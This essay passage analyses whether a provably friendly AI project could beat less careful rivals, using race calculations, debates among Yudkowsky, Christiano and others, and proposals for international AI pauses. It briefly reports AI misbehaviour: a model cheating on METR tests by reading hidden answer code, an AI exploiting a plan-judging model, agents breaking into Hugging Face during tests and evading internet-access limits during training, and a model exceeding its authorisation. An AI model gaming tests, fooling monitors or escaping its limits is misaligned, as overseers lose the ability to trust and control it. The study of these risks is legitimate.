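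GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's 2026 tests is some evidence of this gap. A model that capable could almost certainly have explained, if asked, that the testers wanted it to solve the problem rather than take the answer from hidden code. Cheating on a test is very different from pursuing a harmful goal, and the model may not have considered the testers' wishes at all. But an AI that fails to consider what people want when it acts is not reliably moved by their values, however well it can describe them.

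The same problem could arise if designers used a language model to judge another AI's plans. The AI being judged would have a reason to look for plans that the judge would wrongly approve, and a more capable AI would be better at finding them.

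## Why might a provably friendly project be slower than its rivals?

In the race calculation, a Friendly AI took three times as long to build as its rival, but that ratio was only an example. A real gap could arise because a proof may depend on many steps that must be done in order, and adding people cannot shorten that sequence. It could also arise because a careless rival can skip the safety work and so has less to do.

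### Insights that come one at a time

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely reason for never getting a Friendly AI was serial depth, the number of research steps that must follow one another, with value specification as a possible further obstacle. He expected a theory of stable self-improvement to need a series of insights, and insights tend to build on earlier ones. An unfriendly AI seemed to him easier to assemble from many pieces, which separate teams could make at the same time. Its builders would also gain more from computing power, because they could use trial and error where they lacked understanding.

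Yudkowsky concluded that slower economic growth could give Friendly AI a better chance. A richer world has more AI researchers and computers, so growth hurts Friendly AI's chances if these speed up its rivals' work more than they speed up the chain of insights it depends on. He had grown up thinking of growth as a huge part of human progress, and he still thought this would be roughly right if the future did not depend on a race between two kinds of AI.

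The basic race calculation gave the project a 25% chance when a Friendly AI takes 60 years on average and the rival takes 20. Now add 20 years of serial work that has to come first. The chance that the rival is still unfinished after those 20 years is e^(−20/20), or about 37%, and from then on the race is the same as before:

0.25 × e^(−1) ≈ 9%.

Part of the fall comes from making the whole project longer. If the average stays at 60 years, and 20 of them are serial, the chance is 12%. But serial work also limits what extra researchers can achieve, since they shorten only the work that people can divide:

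| Average time for the divisible work | Chance with no serial work | Chance with 20 serial years first |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 25% | 9% |
| 30 years | 40% | 15% |
| 6 years | 77% | 28% |

Even if the divisible work took no time, the chance of finishing in time could not exceed 37%. If the deadline is near, with an average wait of four years, 20 serial years cut the chance from 6% to 0.04%.

Soares later used a toy example to explain why he worried about this more than about a shortage of people. Suppose that making an AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which extra people can't speed up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings AGI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 years of divisible work.

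Soares expected some of the work to resemble Einstein's development of general relativity, which he thought required a researcher to retreat for years and rebuild the basic concepts. He also thought that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, which are corrected only by a new generation trained in the old framework but young enough to replace it. If safety research has to go through this three times, five years of enormous effort will not be enough. His examples include mathematical analysis and quantum physics, but a few famous cases cannot show how long a sequence of such steps Friendly AI would need, and nobody has measured it. The earlier estimate that 100 researchers might have a 55% chance of finishing the theory in four years assumed that no steps had to happen in sequence, and a single necessary step that takes five years would reduce that chance to zero.

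### Five claims or one?

Paul Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's argument about growth depended on too many things being true. He listed five:

1. The future depends mostly on whether people build a friendly or an unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
3. The result depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals.
4. The main difficulty in producing that theory, compared with building an unfriendly AI, is its serial depth.
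5. A 1% rise in economic activity this year has a noticeable effect on how far people do AI research in parallel.

Christiano did not see how anyone could give any of these five more than a 50% chance, and he gave all of them together less than 1%. He guessed that even if the whole story were true, one year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by the 1% chance leaves an effect of 0.00002%. He thought other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, would easily outweigh it.

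Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look impossible by breaking it into enough steps. The Moon landing would look impossible too if someone listed everything that supposedly had to happen first, especially if some of the steps were unnecessary. He gave odds of between 5:1 and 10:1 that the future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, and at least 10:1 that growth affects AI research. He did not see why the date mattered to the argument. He thought the claims about a theory and its serial depth were a single claim, that Friendly AI contains problems which need insight and are harder to divide than the work on a makeshift rival. He put the odds of that between 2:1 and 4:1, or 67% to 80%, and called it the main weak point. Multiplying his figures gives the argument a probability of roughly 50% to 66%.

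Christiano answered that most events that look unlikely when somebody breaks them down really were unlikely beforehand, as with any winning lottery number. He also described other ways safety might work. For instance, there may be several approaches to AI, and people may just have to think in advance about which ones lead to good outcomes. In some of these cases, more people working at the same time would help. He compared Yudkowsky's view to a claim that hiring more people for a dam makes it less likely that anyone will understand it before it is finished.

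Most of Christiano's doubt concerned growth. Someone can agree that a slightly richer world makes almost no difference and still think that a Friendly AI needs a longer sequence of insights than its rival. In the race calculation, if growth speeds up all the divisible work by 10% for both projects and the serial work still takes 20 years, the chance of finishing in time falls from 9.2% to 8.3%. Yudkowsky expected a change in this direction, but it is small, even with a boost much bigger than the 1% Christiano had in mind.

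Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, thought that economic growth might even make research less parallel. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a career. Her examples were robotic cars and better coffee lids, which leave researchers more time to think. One person can then do in sequence work that several would otherwise have shared, and fewer newcomers have to start from scratch. If a researcher's six hours of thinking a day became seven, 30 years of work would contain as much thinking as 35 did before. But the rival's researchers would get the extra hour too. Growth would help a Friendly AI project only if it sped up the project's insights by more than it brought the deadline forward.

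Rivals also have steps that must be done in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that training an AI consists partly of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but do not make any single experiment shorter. Large groups of researchers also need ways to avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell compares this to a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. If the rival also has five unavoidable years on top of its 20-year average, the Friendly AI's chance of finishing first rises from 9% to 12%.

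Yudkowsky had to claim only that a friendly project has a longer sequence of steps to complete than its rivals. This is likely if the project must both build an AGI and prove things about it, although a rival without the theory may have to take a longer route to a working machine.

### How long have other proofs taken?

Mathematical conjectures, which are statements proposed before anyone has proved or disproved them, give a rough idea of how long difficult proofs take. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the forecasting group AI Impacts had collected in 2014 and checked again in 2020. After accounting for those still open, Bergal found that the share of unresolved conjectures halved about every 117 years.

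On that pattern, a new conjecture has about a 6% chance of an answer within ten years, 11% within 20 and 30% within 60. The average wait is 169 years. A Friendly AI project that needed nothing but one such result would have an 11% chance of finishing before a rival that takes 20 years on average.

This is probably too gloomy, because hard problems are more likely to become famous. Mathematicians settle many questions that never appear on a list of notable conjectures. There may also be a bias the other way, since people may forget old problems that nobody solves. A conjecture has an exact statement, whereas part of the difficulty with MIRI's problems was finding the right question. The past may also be a poor guide now that AI can do some of the work. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions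 to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Bergal's result also bears on serial depth, because the data closely fit an exponential curve, the kind used in the basic race calculation. If every conjecture needed at least 20 years of successive insights, none would be resolved in its first 20 years, and the curve would fit poorly. The close fit is therefore evidence against a long minimum for hard problems in general, but it is weak evidence, because the minimum could vary between problems and the combined data might still look exponential.

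The seL4 kernel is a useful comparison for the engineering that would follow a theory. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. seL4's builders produced a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of code do what their specification requires. The research group Trustworthy Systems puts the total effort at about 25 person-years and thinks a second attempt would take less than ten.

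The seL4 team spent just over two person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof, including nine on tools, methods and libraries. Even without those nine person-years, proving the kernel correct took about five times as much work as producing it. The team expected a similar project using the existing tools to take about twice the effort of ordinary development. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports that, excluding the one-off tools, seL4 cost less than $400 per line, only two or three times as much as an earlier kernel with no proof.

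A Friendly AI project would be more like the first attempt than the second, and its program might be much longer. At seL4's rate, a million lines would need nearly 1,300 person-years of proof, not counting the work of building the tools. The effort could also grow faster than the program's length, because the parts of a program affect one another. One change to less than 5% of seL4's code broke assumptions in many other places, and the team needed about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort, to repair the proof. An AI that rewrote itself would face this problem every time it made a deep change.

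The seL4 proof revealed 144 defects in the kernel's code, beyond the 16 that early use had revealed. But the seL4 team could write down what the kernel should do, and nobody can yet do that for friendliness. Today's AI models also consist mostly of numbers set by training, so a proof about the program that runs them would reveal very little about their goals. Muehlhauser's proposal to prove things only about a top layer of control would suit these methods better, if somebody could design an AI with such a layer.

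Person-years also measure effort, not calendar time, because several people can share the work. The seL4 figures are therefore evidence that proof takes a lot of work, but not that it involves a long sequence of steps that must be done one after another.

### What safety adds to the work

The safety cost is the extra time or money a safe design needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. One reader of Yudkowsky's argument about growth asked why there should be any, if friendly and unfriendly AIs can use the same methods and differ only in their goals. Even if the finished machines are similar, a team that uses only methods it can prove safe has fewer to choose from than a rival that will use any method that works. With the same people, ideas and computers, the rival could copy the careful team's plan and leave out the safety checks, so it need not be slower, and it will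 be faster whenever it finds a shortcut.

Fox made the same general point in the discussion below the essay he wrote with Sotala, though he added that the software company 37signals would disagree. A constraint can stop a team from wasting effort, but rivals could copy any constraint that helped.

Yudkowsky later suggested a minimum for the delay. He compared a responsible team, which hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success, with a team that cuts every corner and has access to the same ideas and similar computers. He expected the responsible team to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. This did not include the time needed for a full proof, so a provably friendly AI would presumably take longer still.

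Yudkowsky had fairly ordinary delays in mind. The careful team has to build monitoring tools, and perhaps a separate AI to inspect the first one. It lets the AI improve only parts of itself small enough to be relatively safe, so people have to do more of the work. The team waits for people to approve decisions, and when something strange happens, it stops to find out why instead of trying patches until the system runs again. Yudkowsky mentioned that NASA had written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the cost per line.

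Two more years matter more when rivals are close to finishing. If the careful team needs exactly two more years and its only rival needs 20 years on average, the careful team has a 90% chance of finishing first. With five rivals that each need two years on average, its chance is less than 1%.

### When every team can cut corners

Each team can choose how careful to be, and its choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Shulman and Armstrong described one such choice in an early outline of the problem. A team could use more computing power to run its AIs much faster or in much greater numbers, but people could then no longer supervise them in detail. The danger would fall on everyone, while the winner would get most of the benefits of being first.

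Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum of µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so any safety a team adds is subtracted from its advantage in skill. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

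A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the others gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a team may know what resources it has without knowing how hard AI will be. All the teams then choose the same level of safety. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that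 case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team lowered its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.5, so the team would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would now be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it would also lose 0.005 and has nothing to gain by changing its safety level.

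The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum skill, µ | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. A wider range of skill also helps, because a small cut in safety is then less likely to change the winner. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

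Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the risk increases when teams know one another's skill. The most skilled team then always wins, but it can only be as safe as its lead allows. At full enmity, its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about one another cannot tell when the race is this close, so they choose a safety level that suits the average case.

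A team that insisted on a proof would, in effect, keep its safety at 1 whatever the others did. The paper does not consider such a team, but its assumptions can be applied to one. Suppose there are two teams with full enmity, µ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's skill. If the rival keeps its safety at 0.5, the careful team wins only when its skill is greater by more than 0.5, which happens 12.5% of the time. The overall risk of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. If the rival knows about the careful team's commitment, its best choice is to raise its own safety to about 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time, and the overall risk is about 12%. So a project that will probably lose can still make the race much safer, provided its rival believes that it will not lower its safety.

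The model is too optimistic in one respect, because its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Shulman and Armstrong noted that in a real race, the teams with the lowest estimates of the danger are more likely to take the lead. The model also assumes that each unit of safety cancels out one unit of skill, so it can't be used to estimate how much time a proof would add.

### Could understanding be the faster route?

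Like Fox's contacts at the institute, who expected a principled design to be faster, a commenter on his essay thought that a team that tried to understand the problem would get results sooner than one that did "stuff that seems like it might work". Someone replied that smarter rivals would do both, understanding as much as they could and filling the gaps with whatever worked.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view of serial depth. He thought that builders of unfriendly AI could use many different makeshift designs. If so, they would not have to wait for a deep theory. A principled team could still be faster if all the makeshift designs ran into the same problem and solving it required the theory.

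Deep learning has been the closest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's 2013 argument about the rivals. Engineers train large neural networks on huge amounts of data without having to know in detail how a network arrives at its answers. This method produced GPT-4 and its successors, and it has improved greatly with more computing power. That progress is what his argument would lead us to expect, and it is strong evidence against the idea that the rivals would be stuck until they found the right principles.

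But deep learning had far more resources than the theory, which MIRI worked on only briefly and on a small scale. If a good theory made each researcher ten times as productive, a field without one but with a hundred times as many researchers would still move ten times as fast. The success of deep learning therefore shows that people can make a lot of progress without a principled design, and that money and computers go to whatever already works, but not that a principled design is slower for a team of the same size.

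Many of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and if they are right, the principled approach could still win. But a breakthrough could come from any part of the field, and companies with large staffs and plenty of computers would be well placed to use it, whoever found it.

### Results that help the rivals too

Wei Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory because he worried about helping careless builders. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, he wrote that this work seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. Only ethics and the methods of philosophy seemed safe to him.

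Keeping to safe topics was not easy. Dai admitted in another discussion that even he was having trouble stopping. He also thought the problems were too closely connected for people to work only on the safe ones. For example, someone working on coherent extrapolated volition would have to ask what a preference is, which leads back to decision theory.

The order of the research could make publication more dangerous. A participant in the discussion under Fox and Sotala's essay suggested that a team might first have to learn how to build an AI that pursues any goal it is given, and only much later learn how to specify the right one. In the meantime, anyone with the published results could build an AI with the wrong goal. Muehlhauser said the institute would decide about secrecy case by case. He was due to meet Yudkowsky and a few others the following week to discuss whether to publish a particular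 result.

A published result can save the Friendly AI project more years than it saves the rival and still lower the project's chance of winning the race. In the basic case of the earlier race calculation, taking one year off the rival's average time cancels the benefit of taking three years off the Friendly AI's. If the project also has 20 years of serial work, one year off the rival's average cancels about seven years off the project's divisible work, but less than two years off its serial work. A result that might leak is therefore much easier to justify if it shortens the serial work.

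Soares made a similar distinction. He rejected the common defence that research is worthwhile if it advances safety more than it advances AI, because he thought such research usually used up serial time to get more of the divisible work done. But he was much more favourable to theoretical work like agent foundations, even when it might help AI builders, because he thought its progress was more serial. Its researchers also weren't publishing record-breaking AI systems, and most machine-learning researchers were paying attention to other things.

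Events since then have fitted Soares's view better than Dai's. AI companies built their current systems by training ever larger neural networks, with no obvious help from MIRI's work on decision theory or logical uncertainty. Dai could fairly reply that the danger would come from a theory good enough to build an AI with, and that MIRI never produced one.

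## Could society give the project more time?

The people building the rival AIs could agree to wait, although the race calculations so far have treated the deadline as outside anyone's control. Waiting would help only if the project is possible and just needs more time.

In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Jacob Steinhardt described an AI that simply answers questions. Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to build one with no goals of its own, but that this would take 50 years longer than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that many approaches would open up if somebody could convince the whole world to stop building AI. Dario Amodei then suggested that such a system was not too hard for people who could spend 100 years on it, and that the real problem was that something else would happen first. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. "I usually figure 200," he said, adding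 that there were very few things people couldn't do in 200 years and giving the joking example of a superintelligence that does not believe in any number between 16 and 18.

The figure of 200 years was a guess. If a Friendly AI takes 60 years on average, as in the basic race calculation, a project with 200 years has a 96% chance of finishing. If it needs just one result as hard as the famous conjectures that Bergal studied, the chance is about 69%. If Goertzel was right that any realistic powerful mind must be somewhat unpredictable, the proof is impossible however long the project has. Still, almost anyone who thinks the project is possible should expect it to do far better with 200 years than with 20, and on this view the obstacle is present society rather than the laws of nature.

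### Organ donors and hockey helmets

Yudkowsky had begun the conversation by saying that civilisation "doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own", and he didn't expect that to change. Muehlhauser gave the fullest argument for this pessimism in 2014, in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence*. He had attended a meeting where prominent people from science, technology, finance and politics discussed their favourite ideas for improving the world. One proposed that countries copy policies that work elsewhere, such as treating everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out. Everybody agreed that this was obviously right but would never happen, and they moved on. At a similar meeting, Muehlhauser asked some economists how to get governments to adopt the most basic recommendations of economics. They laughed and said they had no idea.

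He concluded, "This is not a civilization that should be playing with self-improving AGIs." He thought controlling such a system would be much harder than reforming organ donation. It seems to need a kind of philosophical progress nobody has yet made. People also tend to get things right only after dozens or hundreds of failures, and an arms race could leave them with very few attempts.

The AI arms race resembles a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling noticed among hockey players. A player without a helmet may see and hear slightly better, so players left to themselves hardly ever wear one, although nearly all of them would vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. When they all go without helmets, none of them has an advantage and all are more likely to get hurt. A hockey league can require helmets, but no similar body can impose rules on AI companies in different countries.

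Organ donation is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Politicians do not expect to die because their country has too few donors, so they may have failed to act more from lack of interest than from lack of ability. Governments' responses to dangers that frightened them are a better comparison, and their record is mixed. Muehlhauser noted that the world had avoided all-out nuclear war, if only barely, and had dealt with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But he also quoted David Victor, a professor of international relations, who thought that keeping global warming to two degrees would take heroic actions that would never happen. AI is probably closer to the climate case, because giving up a hugely profitable technology is more like giving up oil than like changing the propellant in spray cans.

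Muehlhauser thought the question would take at least a book to settle, and he did not claim to have settled it. He concluded that a civilisation with little talent for a task should start earlier and spend more on it, just as a short basketball player has to practise more than a tall one. At the time, he counted fewer than five full-time Friendly AI researchers in the world.

### Would people take it seriously in time?

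Yudkowsky's more specific reason for pessimism was that governments cannot act on a danger they don't understand. In the 2013 conversation he ranked several dangers from easiest to hardest to grasp: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He thought governments stopped understanding somewhere between the viruses and the nanotechnology. He also doubted that a modern president would act on a letter like the one Einstein sent to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

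Holden Karnofsky strongly disagreed. He thought it was not that hard to get powerful people to support caution once a technology had military implications, and he expected people to cooperate once they recognised a danger. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and believed that DARPA, the American military research agency, had for a time refused to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

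Yudkowsky raised and rejected the most hopeful theory, which was that everyone would take the problem seriously after a "watershed moment" when people agreed that AI was imminent. Amodei said he had offered that theory too. Yudkowsky preferred to assume that what he saw would continue. When Steinhardt could not name anyone working on how to give an AI the right ultimate goal, Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. He said he would be more optimistic if there were a series of AI disasters that grew gradually, so that people could plot them on neat charts. He didn't expect one, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after a hard takeoff had begun.

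By the autumn of 2026, much of Amodei's prediction had come true, and he was himself among those urging caution. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Amodei published an essay that month called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him.

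Yudkowsky's 30-year prediction has also held up poorly. AI companies have set up whole teams to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, although OpenAI disbanded its best-known team. The incidents of 2026 look a little like the gradual series he had hoped for.

But none of this has given a Friendly AI project much time. In the basic race calculation, a two-week delay raises the chance of success from 25% to about 25.05%, and only if no rival catches up in that time. Fear of rivals still shapes company policy, much as in Schelling's example. In February, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

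Governments have done less than the companies. In late September, President Trump said the United States would not slow AI development. A few days later, he and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence. These talks could lead to a limit on AI development, but the countries have not agreed on one. Amodei was right that people would take the danger seriously, but so far Yudkowsky has been right that civilisation would not handle it.

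Even a long pause would help only if somebody used it well. In 2017, Yudkowsky listed six conditions for an adequate AGI project: trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep its research private, strong security, a commitment to the common good, staff who constantly think about how a design could go wrong, and enough resources to keep up with its rivals. The leading AI companies clearly have the resources, and outside auditors might make their leaders easier to trust. But a company whose agents escape during tests lacks strong security. MIRI tried hard to develop the right habits of thought, but never had anything like the companies' resources.

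### From six months to several decades

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Amodei has asked for about that much time, an extra year or two. Scher and colleagues want a global halt that could last for decades.

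Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project chose a figure in between, ten years. *AI 2040*, which they published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. One commenter on the announcement preferred a policy that mainly restricts the supply of chips, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Others wanted to aim for more than 25 years.

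The race calculation can show what these delays are worth, if work on Friendly AI continues at full speed in the meantime. Suppose that a Friendly AI takes 60 years on average, the rival AI takes m years on average, and an agreement then holds the deadline back by another D years. The project fails only if the rival finishes first and the project also fails to finish during the delay, so its chance of success is

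1 − [60 / (60 + m)] × e^(−D/60).

When m is 20, a ten-year delay gives 1 − 0.75 × 0.846, or about 37%. The second column of figures below shows the results if the rival is only four years away on average. The last column shows the results if the rival is that close and the Friendly AI project must also complete 20 years of serial work before its 60 years of divisible work.

| Delay | Rival in 20 years | Rival in 4 years | Rival in 4 years, with 20 serial years first |
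|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 6% | 0.04% |
| 6 months | 26% | 7% | 0.05% |
| 2 years | 27% | 9% | 0.07% |
| 10 years | 37% | 21% | 0.5% |
| 25 years | 51% | 38% | 14% |
| 50 years | 67% | 59% | 43% |
| 200 years | 97% | 97% | 95% |

An extra year or two hardly helps a project this slow in any column. If the rival is near and there is no serial work, a ten-year delay more than triples the project's chance. With 20 years of serial work, the same delay leaves the chance at only one in 200. A delay doesn't help much unless it is longer than the serial work.

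Short delays can still be useful. Amodei's proposal and *AI 2040* mainly aim to make ordinary AI development safer, and a year could matter a great deal to a company that needs to fix its security. *AI 2040* also leaves room for something like a Friendly AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that, in the best case, researchers use the delay to replace today's systems with a more mathematical AI that they can prove things about.

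### Could anyone enforce it?

Both long delays depend on controlling computer chips. Training a leading AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Training continues there, under a limit on the AIs' ability that rises at the same rate for both countries.

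Scher and colleagues would be stricter. Their proposed agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, which is less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

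Governments would probably miss some chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That would be enough time for a ten-year plan but not for a 50-year halt.

Better methods are a bigger threat to a long halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If so, in three years what takes 16 chips today will take less than one, and home computers will eventually be enough to develop dangerous AI. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

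For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, although they dislike restricting science. They think enforcement is possible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Kokotajlo has been more reluctant to stop researchers from sharing ideas, because outsiders need information to judge whether an AI is safe. He told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that training produces. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's condition that a project be able to keep its research private. Openness makes it easier for outsiders to catch careless developers, but it also spreads knowledge that more careless developers could use.

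Agreements between rival powers also tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten points out that the American and Russian treaties limiting nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In the race calculation, if an agreement could collapse at any time but lasts ten years on average, the project's chance falls only from 37% to 36%.

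That result assumes that a collapse only restarts the race where it left off. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a collapse could be worse than that, because countries that go on building data centres during a slowdown would have far more computing power when the agreement broke. AI could then improve much faster than it would have without the agreement. How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. If the risk of disaster is 10% with no agreement, 2% with one that holds and 50% with one that breaks, the agreement is worth having only if its chance of breaking is below about 17%. Someone who puts the risk without an agreement at 99% has almost nothing to lose by trying one.

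The AI Futures Project proposes an unusual remedy for this problem. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need a regular encrypted message from China to keep working. It is unclear whether any American president would accept this. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right thing to people who were probably not going to listen.

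### What waiting would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The slowdown in *AI 2040* is gentler. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that economic growth roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. People who expect AI to be this powerful can therefore expect to benefit from it even if superintelligence is delayed by ten years.

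Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers that a good AI might prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose a Friendly AI always turns out well, and an AI without a proof turns out well 90% of the time. In the basic race calculation, a ten-year delay then raises the chance of a good outcome from 92.5% to 93.7%. Other catastrophes would cancel this gain if their combined risk was more than about 0.12% a year. If an AI without a proof turns out well only 10% of the time, the delay raises the chance from 32.5% to 42.9%, and the other risks would have to exceed about 2.7% a year to cancel the gain.

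These risks are a strong argument against taking 200 years. If the chance of some other catastrophe is 0.5% a year, the world has a 37% chance of getting through two centuries without one. For reasons like these, Astral Codex Ten concludes that a sensible delay would last decades rather than centuries.

A delay could also pass without much progress on Friendly AI. One commenter on *AI 2040* wanted as much time as possible so that someone might come up with "some miracle", and admitted that he probably couldn't guess what it would be. If Friendly AI research ran at half speed during a ten-year delay, the project's chance would rise from 25% to 31%, instead of to 37%. If the research stopped, the chance would stay at 25%.

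Yudkowsky thought that most of the work on a Friendly AI lay in building the AI itself, and a theory good enough for that would bring superintelligence closer. Scher and colleagues say that the research ban in MIRI's treaty might have to cover approaches other than today's methods if they seemed likely to succeed. Under a strict reading, the treaty could outlaw most of MIRI's original project until governments lifted the ban.

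The treaty might also end before anyone had a proof. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include a field of alignment research with years of success, wide agreement that its methods work, and a single closely monitored project to build the AI. Researchers could meet them all with heuristic safety alone.

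## Could more able researchers, human or artificial, finish the work sooner?

A project that cannot get more time might still finish early enough if better researchers worked on it. In 2011 Wei Dai argued that cloning or embryo selection could greatly increase the number of people as gifted as John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. He wanted someone to invest in these technologies and try to delay all significant AI work until the children were old enough to work on Friendly AI.

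Dai gave more detail in *Modest Superintelligences* (2012). A country would clone people of von Neumann's ability, educate them very well and raise them from birth to work together towards a goal, such as emulating human brains on computers. He estimated the cost at $10 million per clone and around $100 billion in total, which he compared to the Apollo programme. That total would pay for 10,000 clones, although his post gives the number as 100,000.

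A clone would have von Neumann's genes but not his luck, and readers of the post worked out how much this matters. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that von Neumann was one in a billion, or six standard deviations above average, and that genes account for half of the variation between people. Then about half of his advantage came from his genes, and the typical clone would be three standard deviations above average, or roughly one in 750. More than ten million people alive today are that able. For the typical clone to be among the 10,000 ablest people in the world, or one in 800,000, genes would have to account for nearly 80% of the variation.

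One reader therefore asked why the project should not hire brilliant people who already exist. Dai replied that he would be happy with that if cloning turned out not to be worth the trouble, but he expected clones with the same upbringing to have similar values and so to work together more easily. They would probably also make the same mistakes, which is a serious weakness in a team that has to find the errors in its own philosophy.

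Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the five researchers behind logical induction, now works on a version of this strategy. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years at MIRI, he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doubts anyone alive is. He later co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of the cells that become children. In his Manifund appeal for funds, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he calls this technology the best hope for producing a generation that can deal with the threat from AGI.

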